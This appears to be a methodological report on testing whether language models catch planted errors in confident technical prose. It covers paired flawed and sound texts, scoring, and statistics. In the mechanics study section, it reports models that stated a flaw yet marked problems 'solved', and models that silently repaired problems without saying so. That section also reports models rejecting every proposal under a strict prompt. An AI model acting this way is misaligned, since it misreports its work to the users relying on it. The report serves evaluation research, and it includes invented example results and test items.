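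Nguyen and Bagci also had models review papers with five wrong numbers. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the reviewers' scores fell by at most about 3 points out of 100. A review can repeat a false result in its summary without objecting to it, so a marking program that looks for "820 kWh" in a reply would count a faithful summary as a detection.

A tester can measure the effect of the task by giving separate copies of the model the same planted error with different tasks. One copy could summarise the block passage, another edit it, a third use it to plan the village's storage and a fourth answer the question about the kettle. If only the last two responses point out the error, the model can evidently recognise it but does so only when it has to use the number.

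## Writing the passage in a confident expert voice

A model might catch an error in a bare sentence and miss the same error in a polished report. Testers usually want the passage to sound expert because the texts that users can't check themselves sound that way. But "expert-sounding" covers several features, which may not all have the same effect.

| Feature | Example in the block passage | How it could lower a model's guard |
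|---|---|---|
| Certainty | "The module unquestionably stores 820 kWh." | Writers often hedge what they are unsure of, so a flat statement suggests that somebody checked it. |
| Jargon | "Gravitational storage with regenerative descent" | The terms resemble those in correct technical texts. |
| Procedural completeness | Sections on the hoist, controls, brakes and test schedule | An author this thorough seems unlikely to have made a basic mistake. |
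| Citations | A reference to a journal article after the figure | Other experts seem to have reviewed the figure already. |
| Credentials | "Our chief engineer, a professor of mechanics, confirmed this." | The engineer's standing takes the place of evidence. |
| Length | Five pages of accurate text around the same sentence | The model has many other claims to check. |

Credentials are easily confused with evidence. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark on bias in news, counts an expert's endorsement as a trigger only when it replaces the evidence a claim needs. This includes a warning from a "leading nutrition expert" but excludes a researcher giving the sample size and result of her study. A tester who adds a professor to the passage should therefore not let the professor supply new data.

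Real experts also write with less certainty than the stereotype suggests. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to classify the wording of papers. In most fields, nearly all papers contained hedges, though hedging was less common in an electronics journal and a mathematical one. Words that boost certainty were less common than hedges. A passage full of "clearly" and "undoubtedly" may therefore sound more like an advertisement than a paper.

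In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the language models' wrong answers contained no hedge. But hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% against 40%), so it is not unreasonable for a reader to trust an unhedged answer slightly more.

### PHYSDOX and procedural completeness

*PHYSDOX*, a June 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, provides the most relevant evidence on completeness. It tests how models sort plans for experiments with body sensors. Of its 683 expert-labelled plans, 232 are valid, 74 have a minor issue and 377 have a fatal violation. Two annotators labelled each plan independently and agreed on 91.4% of them, and a senior expert settled the rest.

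Liu and colleagues tested six models with four strategies, all of them forms of direct test. They asked for a label directly, asked for step-by-step reasoning first, took the majority of three answers, or added a report from a program that checks some of the constraints by fixed rules.

The main score is macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

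F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so the 74 minor cases count as much as the 377 fatal ones. A program that called every plan fatal would get 55% of the plans right. It would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 55% on the fatal label, for an F1 of 71%, but its F1 on the other two labels would be zero, so its macro-F1 would be only 23.7%.

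DeepSeek V4 Flash with majority voting had the best macro-F1, 53.0, and Claude Opus 4.7 with the rule checker reached 52.6. A simple keyword rule scored 43.0, although Liu and colleagues tuned its thresholds on the correct labels, which a real user could not do. GPT-5.5 never scored above 38.5, even though it caught the highest share of fatal violations, 83.8%.

The best-scoring setup missed 20.2% of the fatal violations, which are the 76 misses described earlier. The model failed to detect 54% of these and detected the other 46% but understated their severity. It labelled most of the missed plans "minor" and only 5.3% of all the fatal plans "valid". Counting every label except "valid" as a flag would lower the miss rate to 5.3%, but some of those flags would probably be for the wrong problem.

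Liu and colleagues also report that models flagged 20.85% of the valid plans on average, counting "minor" as a flag and leaving out two of the six models. The best-scoring setup flagged 31.9%. These figures are probably too low, because they conflict with the reported accuracies. The best-scoring setup got 62.4% of the 683 plans right, or 426, and 301 of those 426 were fatal. It therefore recognised at most 125 of the 232 valid plans, so its false alarm rate was at least 46%. The same calculation for all 16 setups with both figures gives an average of at least 52%. GPT-5.5's macro-F1 also fits the accuracies better than it fits the reported false alarms. GPT-5.5 scored 37.8 when asked for a label directly, but would have scored at least 49 with the reported false alarms.

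One of the missed plans uses three radars to measure the heart and breathing rates of seated people from 1.5 m away. The radars send out radio waves and detect tiny chest movements from changes in the reflection. The plan specifies the radar models, reference sensors, filters and statistics, and gives an expected average heart rate error of less than 2 beats a minute. It also puts a 5 mm plate between the radar and the person. The plate's material is indicated only in the equipment list, which includes "a metal plate". Liu and colleagues elsewhere describe it as aluminium.

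A radio wave entering a metal loses strength by a factor of e, about 2.7, over each skin depth δ:

δ = √(ρ / (π × f × μ)),

where ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f is the wave's frequency and μ is the metal's magnetic permeability. For aluminium, ρ is 2.65 × 10⁻⁸ ohm-metres and μ is 4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre. At 77 GHz, the skin depth is 0.3 micrometres, so the plate is about 17,000 skin depths thick. Even kitchen foil would block the signal. The radar would receive only the reflection from the plate, and no filter could recover a heartbeat from that.

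The example is memorable but not typical. Only 11 of the 377 fatal plans have a blocked signal path, and models caught 93.2% of these on average, a higher share than for any other kind of fatal plan. They caught only 34.9% of the plans in which the signal is too weak to stand out from the noise.

This difference fits a wider pattern in which models miss more of the violations that are implicit. Before testing the models, Liu and colleagues ranked the 12 kinds of fatal violation by how far a reader has to combine separate parts of the plan or supply unstated facts. The ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the models' miss rates. This measure compares two rank orders and equals 1 if they match exactly. The experts' catch rate was 49.6 percentage points higher than the models' for the six most implicit kinds, and 24.2 points higher for the six most explicit. The 49.6 figure must be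 slightly too high, because no six kinds in the study's table have an average gap above 48.0, but the difference remains large.

The experts caught at least 92.6% of each kind of violation, so the violations are recognisable. People without specialist training caught 51% overall and 18% of the sampling errors, so users like them could not rely on spotting what the model missed.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models take a complete procedure as a sign of physical validity, which they call "scaffold bias". They inferred this from the misses, without varying how complete the procedures were. Models may instead find it hard to combine several facts, whatever text surrounds them. The explanation also fits the false alarms poorly, because models flagged many valid plans that were presumably just as complete. A better test would be to delete the filters and statistics from the radar plan, keep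 the plate, and see whether models catch the flaw more often.

### Prestige, references and credentials

Author prestige is easier to vary because a tester can change only the names at the top of a paper. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, the August 2026 audit of AI reviewers, did this with 165 machine-learning manuscripts, 55 of which also had versions with planted errors. Each manuscript appeared with no authors listed, with authors from highly ranked institutions, and with authors from invented, obscure ones.

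Author prestige made no detectable difference. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave average scores of 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 in the three conditions. The odds of detecting an error were 9% higher with prestigious authors than with none, a difference that is well within chance and would raise a detection rate of 12% to 13%. But these two older models found so few errors under the ordinary prompt that detection could hardly have fallen further, and current models may respond differently.

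References have a less consistent effect. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims with a real reference, a fabricated one or none. Fabricated references raised the error rate on true claims for every model, by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, they lowered the error rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 (by 6.5 points), Llama 3.1 8B (by 13.9 points) and GPT-5.4 mini, but raised it slightly for two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini.

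The first three models seem to have become more suspicious of any claim that came with a fabricated reference. If the experiment had tested only false claims, such references would have appeared to make these models more accurate. The prestige of the cited journal made no consistent difference, which agrees with the audit. However, a small language model graded the replies, and it may have marked some wrong for repeating a fabricated reference rather than for denying a true claim.

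Credentials attached to a claim may have more influence than an affiliation on a title page. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports that models' bias towards an endorsed answer increases with the endorser's rank, with titles such as "Chief Medical Officer" among the most effective. *Belief in Authority* (2026) criticises earlier experiments of this type as unrealistic because they inserted fake references or lines such as "I am an expert" into otherwise unchanged text. To learn how models handle real documents, a tester should put the credentials where a real author would.

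### Tone and supporting explanations

The best experiment on tone used human readers. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one piece of AI reasoning about a moral situation and asked whether it contained an error. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely", "suggests") or confident ("definitely", "without doubt").

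Readers reported an error in 69% of the contradictory pieces of reasoning, 39% of those with a missing step and 15.5% of the sound ones. Confident wording cut the odds of reporting an error by 39% compared with neutral wording. That would lower a detection rate of 69% to 58% and a false alarm rate of 15.5% to 10%. We can't tell from the published estimate whether confident wording made readers worse at distinguishing sound from flawed reasoning or only less inclined to object, because it combines both kinds of reasoning.

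Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, separated these two effects in models. They asked 14 models to judge proposed answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation supporting the answer. With a plain explanation, the models rejected 29.7% of wrong answers, down from 42.4%, and 12.6% of correct answers, down from 23.3%. On average, they became more likely to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

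The controls in this study help separate the effects of the features in the table. Generic explanatory text that didn't address the question made the models slightly more likely to reject an answer. An explanation borrowed from another question in the same field made all 14 models much more likely to reject it. Deliberately persuasive arguments worked no better on average than plain ones. Extra length and technical vocabulary therefore don't seem to make a model more likely to accept an answer by themselves, but a reason that supports the specific claim often does. In the block passage, such a reason could be that "the block's great mass lets it store 820 kWh".

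Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna showed the opposite effect, rejecting more wrong answers when these came with explanations. The task also depended on pictures, so I expect the direction of the average effect to carry over to physics prose more reliably than its size.

Other studies show that wording can raise the scores models give. All 14 models in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) gave inflated scores to wrong maths solutions that contained persuasive language. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite machine-learning papers without doing any new research, and AI reviewers then scored the papers 0.45 points higher. But the rewriting model had seen the original AI review and could respond to its criticisms, so the gain doesn't come from a confident voice alone.

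*BadScientist* (2025) found that AI reviewers of fabricated papers often raised integrity concerns but still recommended acceptance. A tester should therefore read the model's objections as well as its final rating.

### Over-rating weak proposals

Models also approve many weak proposals that nobody has rewritten to fool them. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and removed the results. They used the conference reviewers' soundness scores to label 458 proposals as low in soundness and 641 as high. Twelve models then judged whether each proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis.

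With a standard prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the weak proposals on average. Ho and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to assume low soundness unless the idea and the design were clearly strong. The table shows the percentage of proposals the models rejected.

| Model | Standard prompt: weak | Standard prompt: sound | Strict prompt: weak | Strict prompt: sound |
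|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6 | 25.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2 | 2.8 | 72.2 | 33.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0 | 3.9 | 89.1 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0 | 0.6 | 39.3 | 23.9 |
| Average of 12 models | 26.0 | 8.2 | 80.1 | 63.8 |

The strict prompt cut wrong approvals from 74.0% to 19.9%, but the models then rejected almost two thirds of the sound proposals. The gap between the rejection rates for weak and sound proposals hardly changed, at 18 percentage points with the standard prompt and 16 with the strict one, so the strict prompt mostly made the models reject more proposals without making them better at telling weak ones from sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, which would look like perfect detection in a test without sound proposals.

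The labels are open to dispute because the reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text that the models received. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged weak.

The models can recognise a flaw if it is serious enough. When Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced the experiments with ones that didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The 820 kWh error is also severe, but it is much harder to notice than an experiment on the wrong subject because finding it requires a calculation.

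Models can also under-rate claims. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models short records of biology experiments and asked how likely a related hypothesis was to be true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave probabilities that were too low on average. The records contained little persuasive prose, which might explain the difference, but the task and the models also differed, and neither study varied the voice.

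### An experiment that would isolate the voice

To measure the effect of voice, a tester could write the same physics in three voices and make a flawed and a sound version of each. For the block passage, the flawed versions of the main sentence could be:

- Plain: "Raising the 12-tonne block 25 m stores 820 kWh."
- Hedged: "Raising the 12-tonne block 25 m probably stores 820 kWh."
- Confident: "Raising the 12-tonne block 25 m unquestionably stores 820 kWh."

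In the sound versions, the figure is 0.82 kWh instead of 820 kWh. The surrounding sentences should match the tone of the sentence containing the figure, since a single hedge could draw attention to the number. Any hedges must also leave the claim intact. "Roughly 820 kWh" is still absurd, but "roughly" could make a 20% error an acceptable approximation.

The flawed and sound versions should match in everything except the flaw. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) deals with benchmarks in which hedges, negations and length can give away the false statement. A language model can write the variants using, for instance, the prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which asks it to change the level of confidence but keep the meaning. *MetaFaith* (2025) includes a prompt for scoring how assertive a statement sounds from 0 to 1, which could confirm that the three voices differ. The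 tester should also have a program compare the numbers across variants, because the rewriting model may correct the 820 without flagging the change.

Each text then goes to the model in a separate conversation with the same task. The result for each voice is a detection rate D and a false alarm rate F. Signal detection theory, which Cai and colleagues also used, turns these into two measures:

d′ = z(D) − z(F) and c = −½ × (z(D) + z(F)),

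where z converts a percentage into the matching point on a standard normal distribution. A higher d′ means that the model is better at telling flawed texts from sound ones. A higher c means that it is more reluctant to object to either. The table gives invented results for a plain voice and two possible outcomes for a confident one.

| Result | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
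| Plain voice | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Confident voice, model objects less to everything | 55% | 11% | 1.35 | 0.55 |
| Confident voice, model tells the versions apart less well | 55% | 33% | 0.57 | 0.16 |

Detection falls by 15 points in both cases, so the detection rate alone can't distinguish them. They call for different remedies, because a stricter prompt might restore the lost detections in the first case but would mainly add false alarms in the second.

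The experiment needs many passages. With 100 per voice, the margin of error on the difference between two detection rates is about 13 percentage points if the tester treats the samples as independent. Using the same passages in every voice should narrow that margin. The tester can compare jargon, references, credentials and each of the other features separately with the plain voice, since testing all combinations of six features would take 64 versions of every passage.

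No published study appears to have run this experiment on language models with physics prose. Park and colleagues came closest by pairing each of three tones with both sound and flawed reasoning, but their findings on tone come from human readers and moral situations. Khurana and colleagues paired references with both true and false claims, but kept the references separate from tone. If a model misses an error in a confident passage, a tester has no good reason to blame the confidence without also trying the plain version.

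## Pairing flawed texts with sound ones and scoring the replies

A model that objected to everything would get full marks on a test made up only of flawed texts, such as BullshitBench. The tester therefore shows the model the flawed and sound versions of each passage in separate conversations and scores the two replies as a pair.

A joint success is a pair in which the model handles both versions correctly. For the block passage, it has to flag the 820 kWh in the flawed version and summarise the sound version without objecting to the 0.82 kWh. A model that always objects or never objects has no joint successes. A model that flags texts at random with probability b succeeds on b × (1 − b) of the pairs, which is at most 25%.

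The same detection and false alarm rates can produce different joint success rates. Suppose a model flags 80% of the flawed versions and 20% of the sound ones. Its joint success rate is 60% if all its false alarms are in pairs whose error it also flags, and 80% if they are all in pairs whose error it misses. A result near 60% would suggest that the model objects to some passages whatever number they contain.

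### Thirty pairs of mechanics problems

Yang and Wang's October 2026 study, the source of the beam with the contradictory gauge, is probably the most careful paired test of physical impossibility so far. They gave 14 models 30 pairs of problems, six from each of five families, and 25 other problems that had no flawed version. The last three columns of the table cover three of the models and show how many of the six flawed versions in each family each model rejected.

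| Family | What makes the flawed version impossible | GPT-5.5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel beam over two spans, with a sunken middle support | The load is greater than the load at which the beam collapses. | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Beam on a bed that can push but not pull | A gauge shows the lifted end moving down. | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Curved strip that should snap from one shape to another | The strip is too flat to snap. | 6 | 6 | 4 |
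| Turbine disk in a spin test | The test speed is above the speed at which the disk bursts. | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Disk shrunk onto a shaft | The text says the fit stays tight after a test that loosens it. | 5 | 6 | 0 |

The prompt asked for numerical answers and did not mention that a problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". A program counted "cannot solve" or a missing answer as a rejection. Joint success was stricter than in the block example because the model had to get every answer right on the sound version.

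Yang and Wang solved each problem by two independent methods and kept it only if the results agreed to one part in a million on every number. For three of the families, including the one with the gauge, the structural simulation program OpenSees also confirmed every planted flaw. The problems then had to pass further checks, which Yang and Wang call acceptance gates. The main ones were:

- The situation had to be at least 5% away from the point where the behaviour changes, for example from full contact to lift-off.
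- Each known textbook shortcut had to get at least one answer wrong by more than 10%, so that a model could not pass by using it.
- Any other reasonable reading of the text had to give almost the same answers, within a third of the marking tolerance.
- A small percentage change in any input could change an answer by at most 50 times that percentage.

Two solvers can still share an assumption that the text doesn't state. In the steel-beam family, two beams of different strength meet at the middle support, and the text doesn't specify which one governs there. Both solvers use the weaker one, as standard theory requires. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) returned to this family with new problems and found that using the stronger beam would make 14 of 20 "impossible" versions solvable.

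### The beam and the gauge

The beam in the gauge example is 7.8 m long. It carries a load of 130 kN (about 13 tonnes) at 3.7 m from its left end and one of 510 kN at 6.2 m. Together these balance like a single load of 640 kN at

(130 × 3.7 + 510 × 6.2) / 640 = 5.69 m.

A perfectly stiff beam on a bed that can't pull on it stays in contact along its whole length only if the combined load acts within the beam's middle third, which here runs from 2.6 m to 5.2 m. This load acts beyond that range, so the left end should lift. A real beam bends, so the full calculation has to find both the beam's shape and the length of the contact zone. In that calculation, the left 2.15 m of the beam lifts off the bed, and the end rises 3.49 mm.

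The gauge reads 3.49 mm upward in the sound version and 2.84 mm downward in the flawed one. Everything else is the same, including the five questions, which ask which ends lift and what the contact length, peak ground reaction, largest sagging moment and uplift are. The equations have only one solution for these loads, so the flawed reading is impossible for this beam.

This family also shows that the detail changed between versions can give away an answer, so a tester should check for this. In five of its six pairs, the gauge reading in the sound version is one of the answers the model has to give. Haiku 4.5 got the uplift right in five of the six sound versions, but in none of the five separate problems from the same family.

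The changed number can also reveal which version is flawed. Yang and Wang later checked how well it separated the two groups without any mechanics. In random pairs of one flawed and one sound version from the same family, the flawed one had the more extreme number 94% of the time for the steel beams and always for the other four families. There is no evidence that models used this cue, but a test of stored energy would have the same weakness if all its flawed versions overstated the energy. A model that rejects large numbers would then seem to understand energy. Including both understatements and overstatements removes the cue. In the follow-up, Yang and Wang chose the numbers so that the flawed version had the more extreme one in 48% to 57% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

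### Solving and rejecting

The table shows the first run of nine of the 14 models.

| Model | Separate problems solved (of 25) | Sound versions solved (of 30) | Flawed versions rejected (of 30) | Sound versions rejected (of 30) | Joint successes (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Opus 5.5 | 23 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Fable 5.1 | 23 | 30 | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 | 28 | 0 | 26 |
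| Opus 5 | 25 | 29 | 23 | 0 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 18 | 28 | 1 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 19 | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 | 25 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | 10 | 14 | 0 |

Models that solved more of the separate problems generally rejected more flawed versions, with a rank correlation of 0.70 across the 14 models. But there were large exceptions. Opus 4.8 solved 19 problems and rejected only 7 flawed versions, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28.

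GPT-5.5 also rejected 12 flawed versions whose sound partner it could not solve. It named the planted flaw in 26 of its 28 rejections, so these were not lucky guesses. Rejecting a flawed version can require less than solving the sound one; a model needs to know only which way the end moves to reject the gauge reading, but it must get five answers right to solve the problem. Reporting only joint successes would therefore understate how well GPT-5.5 detects flaws, so testers should also report the separate rates.

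### Noticing a flaw and still reporting "solved"

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of their 90 flawed versions. All 12 replies stated the flaw and then reported the problem as "solved". In 11 of them, the model answered a repaired version of the problem. In eight of those 11, it ignored the gauge and gave the correct solution for the lifted beam. In the twelfth reply, Opus 5 worked out what happens when a load is removed from a beam that could never have carried it.

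These replies are flags under this report's definition, and counting them would raise the three models' combined detection rate from 87% to 100%. In five of the 11 repairs, the model mentioned the change only in its prose, not in the structured answer.

Two AI coders, GPT-6-Sol and Sonnet 5.5, labeled what each reply stated, and GPT-6-Astra settled their disagreements. All three were also being tested, but they weren't told which model had written each reply. The two coders' Cohen's kappa on the three kinds of miss was 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. No human expert checked the labels. The evidence for the repairs is stronger, because a program also compared the numbers in the replies with the solutions to the repaired problems.

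The same three models did worse on 20 pairs of simpler problems, each on a single topic. They failed to reject 23 of 60 flawed versions, and only 11 of those replies stated the flaw. Among the seven models that did best on the hard problems, 25 of 43 misses on the simple ones showed no sign of a check, compared with none of 13 on the hard ones. Perhaps a model runs into the contradiction while doing a long calculation but can go straight to the answer on a simple problem. The two sets also had different kinds of flaw, which could explain the difference. The block passage is more like the simple problems.

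A model can also repair a problem without saying so. In the follow-up, Opus 5 correctly used the weaker of the two steel beams in all 19 sound versions where the choice affected the answers. In 11 of the 19 impossible versions that it accepted, its answers matched the stronger beam, which often made the problem solvable.

Yang and Wang then tested whether Opus 5 could recognise the impossible designs. It accepted 21 of 40 impossible designs when asked for a full set of answers, and ten of those 21 replies even included a statement that the load or speed was beyond the limit. When asked only whether the stated load or speed could be reached, it rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the 40 sound ones. The 21 acceptances therefore don't reflect a general inability to judge whether a design is possible, though the separate question can't show what the model detected while writing a full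 answer.

Studies of questions with missing information have found a similar gap. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, trained an open Qwen3 reasoning model to decline such questions. After training, the model recognised the problem in its reasoning for 77.8% of them but declined only 63.6%. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), a smaller Qwen3 model identified a missing premise in nearly four out of five unanswerable cases but made up an answer 42.7% of the time.

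### A retest, and the effect of a "flawed" status

About a day after the first run, Yang and Wang retested four Anthropic models with the original prompt. Opus 5 rejected 12 of the 30 flawed versions, down from 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs. It solved 28 sound versions, compared with 29 before, so it had not become worse at mechanics. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.5 hardly changed. Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model behind the service or whether Opus 5 varies more between runs than the earlier three had shown.

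Over the same period they also ran the four models with a different answer form. The new form replaced the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and had entries for the type of defect and a reason, but it contained no instruction to check the problem. Each table cell gives the result with the original form, then with the new one.

| Model | Flawed versions rejected | Sound versions solved | Sound versions rejected | Joint successes |
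|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 0 → 2 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 1 → 0 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 7 |

With the new form, the models missed almost no flaws, but three of them solved fewer sound problems. Sonnet 5.5, which had already rejected most flaws, had one fewer joint success. The form listed possible defects, including "physically impossible data", so it probably prompted the models to check for errors as well as giving them a better way to report them. A plausibility test is no longer fully unprompted if its answer form includes a box for errors.

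The follow-up suggests that such gains depend on the problems. On one set of beams, Opus 5 rejected 3 of 20 flawed versions with the ordinary form, 10 with a clearer rule about when to decline, and 14 when it could also give each answer its own status. On 40 new impossible designs, adding the separate statuses to the clearer rule raised its rejections only from 19 to 20.

Under another prompt in the follow-up, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost nine, and declining to answer earned none. With this prompt, Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 flawed disks, up from 5, and none of the sound ones. Haiku 5.5, given the same prompt, rejected 16 of 20 sound beams.

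These results should carry over only partly to confident prose. The models Yang and Wang tested had to calculate with every important number, and the answer form always let them decline. A model summarising the block passage has neither advantage. The five problem families are also a narrow sample, and Yang and Wang chose them partly because Sonnet 5 had failed on trial problems, which makes that model look worse. This kind of problem is now almost too easy for the best models. In the follow-up, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra together rejected 209 of 210 flawed versions, some only 0.01% beyond the limit, with no false alarms.

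### Four grades for each reply

A single pass-or-fail score would hide most of these differences. The tester can instead record separately whether each reply to a flawed version shows that the model noticed a problem, locates the error, explains it correctly, and reports it where the user will act on it. The table shows grades for some possible replies to a request for an investor summary of the block passage.

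| Reply | Notices | Locates | Explains | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some of the technical figures may merit verification." | Yes | No | No | Weakly |
| "820 kWh is too high, because the hoist loses 15% of the energy." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The module stores 0.82 kWh", with no comment | Probably | Probably | No | No |
| A note at the end says that the block can store only 0.82 kWh, but the summary promises investors 820 kWh. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
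| "The block can store only 0.82 kWh (m × g × h), so the stated capacity is 1,000 times too high." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The detection rate should count replies that locate the error and report it. The other grades help explain the misses. If the model's reasoning is visible, the tester can use it to grade whether the model noticed the error and grade the rest from the final reply, much as Gu and colleagues scored detection and declining separately. A model can do the marking, but if it gives only a single grade, a reply with a buried objection can look like one with none, as the dispute over BullshitBench showed.

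The separate grades matter more on some tasks than on others. In another part of the mechanics study, 13 models each critiqued 21 worked solutions with one wrong step. They detected 261 of the 273 errors and pointed to the right step in 259, so grading location separately added almost nothing. Grading the reason for an objection mattered more, because none of gpt-oss-120b's 10 rejections of flawed versions named the flaw, while 275 of the other models' 279 did.

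The tester should also grade replies to the sound versions, recording whether the model objected, what it objected to, and whether it completed the task correctly. An objection to something other than the planted error may be justified, in which case the passage needs correcting and the reply is not a false alarm.

### How many pairs and how many runs

Small tests leave wide margins of error. Fable 5.1 solved 23 of the 25 separate problems, or 92%. If those problems are a random sample from a larger set, the Wilson interval gives a range for the share it would solve in the whole set:

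(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of problems and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.92 and n = 25, the interval runs from 75% to 98%. Seven of the 14 models solved between 22 and 25 problems, so the test can't show which of them is best.

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), would give 81% to 103%, and the upper end is impossible. For a model with no false alarms in 30 sound versions, it would give a margin of zero, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 11%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that error bars of the familiar kind are usually much too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, on which that formula rests.)

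For a model with a detection rate of 80%, 100 pairs give a Wilson interval of 71% to 87%, and 400 pairs give 76% to 84%. These intervals apply only to errors like the ones in the test. Thirty pairs that all contained a wrong unit prefix would be little evidence of how well a model catches a violated conservation law.

Repeating the test on the same pairs helps less than adding new ones. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems and split the uncertainty in the average score into two parts:

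variance = (B + W/R) / N,

where N is the number of problems and R the number of runs. B measures how much the success rate differs between problems, and W how much results vary between runs of the same problem. More runs reduce only the second part. W was typically about a third of B, so even unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Doubling the number of problems narrows it by 29%.

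Zhou and colleagues recommend running each problem two or three times to measure the variation and spending the rest of the budget on more problems. For a plausibility test, those runs should be on different days. Zhou and colleagues sent all five runs of a problem in one batch, so their estimate may not include changes over time like the drop in Opus 5's rejections. Repeats are still needed when a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, is set to zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that results varied between runs even at that setting.

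A model's total score can also stay nearly the same between runs while its individual verdicts change. In the follow-up mechanics study, Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed disks in one run and 8 in another, but its verdict changed on 7 of the 18. Those changes would matter more than the total to a user relying on one reply about one design.

### Comparing two models on the same pairs

When two models read the same texts, the texts on which they disagree give the best evidence of a difference between them, and McNemar's test uses only those texts. Yang and Wang used the test to compare Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 on 21 flawed versions that they added after planning the comparison.

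| | Opus 4.8 rejected | Opus 4.8 did not reject |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 rejected | 5 | 15 |
| Opus 5 did not reject | 1 | 0 |

The models disagreed on 16 flawed versions, and Opus 5 was right on 15 of them. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. Of the 65,536 equally likely outcomes of 16 tosses, 17 have at most one head and 17 have at most one tail, so the chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 1 is 34/65,536, or 0.05%. Yang and Wang had planned six such comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would look this uneven by chance, and their correction for this raised the figure to 0.26%.

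The retest gave much weaker evidence that Opus 5 was better. The two models disagreed on only two of the 21 flawed versions, and although Opus 5 was right on both, equally good models would produce a split that one-sided half the time. McNemar's test allows for luck on individual items, but not for changes in a model's behavior from one day to the next. A tester should therefore run both models over the same period and repeat the comparison before calling one better.

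Repeated runs on the same text should not be counted as separate texts in the test, as Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. Suppose two models disagree on five texts, and one model does better on four of them. Two equally good models would split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time. Four more runs with exactly the same replies add no information about which model is better, but counting them as separate texts would turn the split into 20 to 5 and lower the probability to 0.4%. Kübler and colleagues instead average each model's results on each text and compare the averages.

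The test should also compare joint successes, not just flags on the flawed versions.

### What the rates mean for a user

The earlier model with a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 15% had a precision of only 17% when 5% of the documents were flawed. A model with rates of 80% and 20% would have the same precision. Among 1,000 such documents, it would flag 40 of the 50 flawed ones and 190 of the 950 sound ones, so its precision would be 40/230, or about 17%.

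The precision is the same because, for a given share of flawed texts, it depends only on the ratio of the two rates:

right flags / wrong flags = (detection rate / false alarm rate) × (flawed texts / sound texts).

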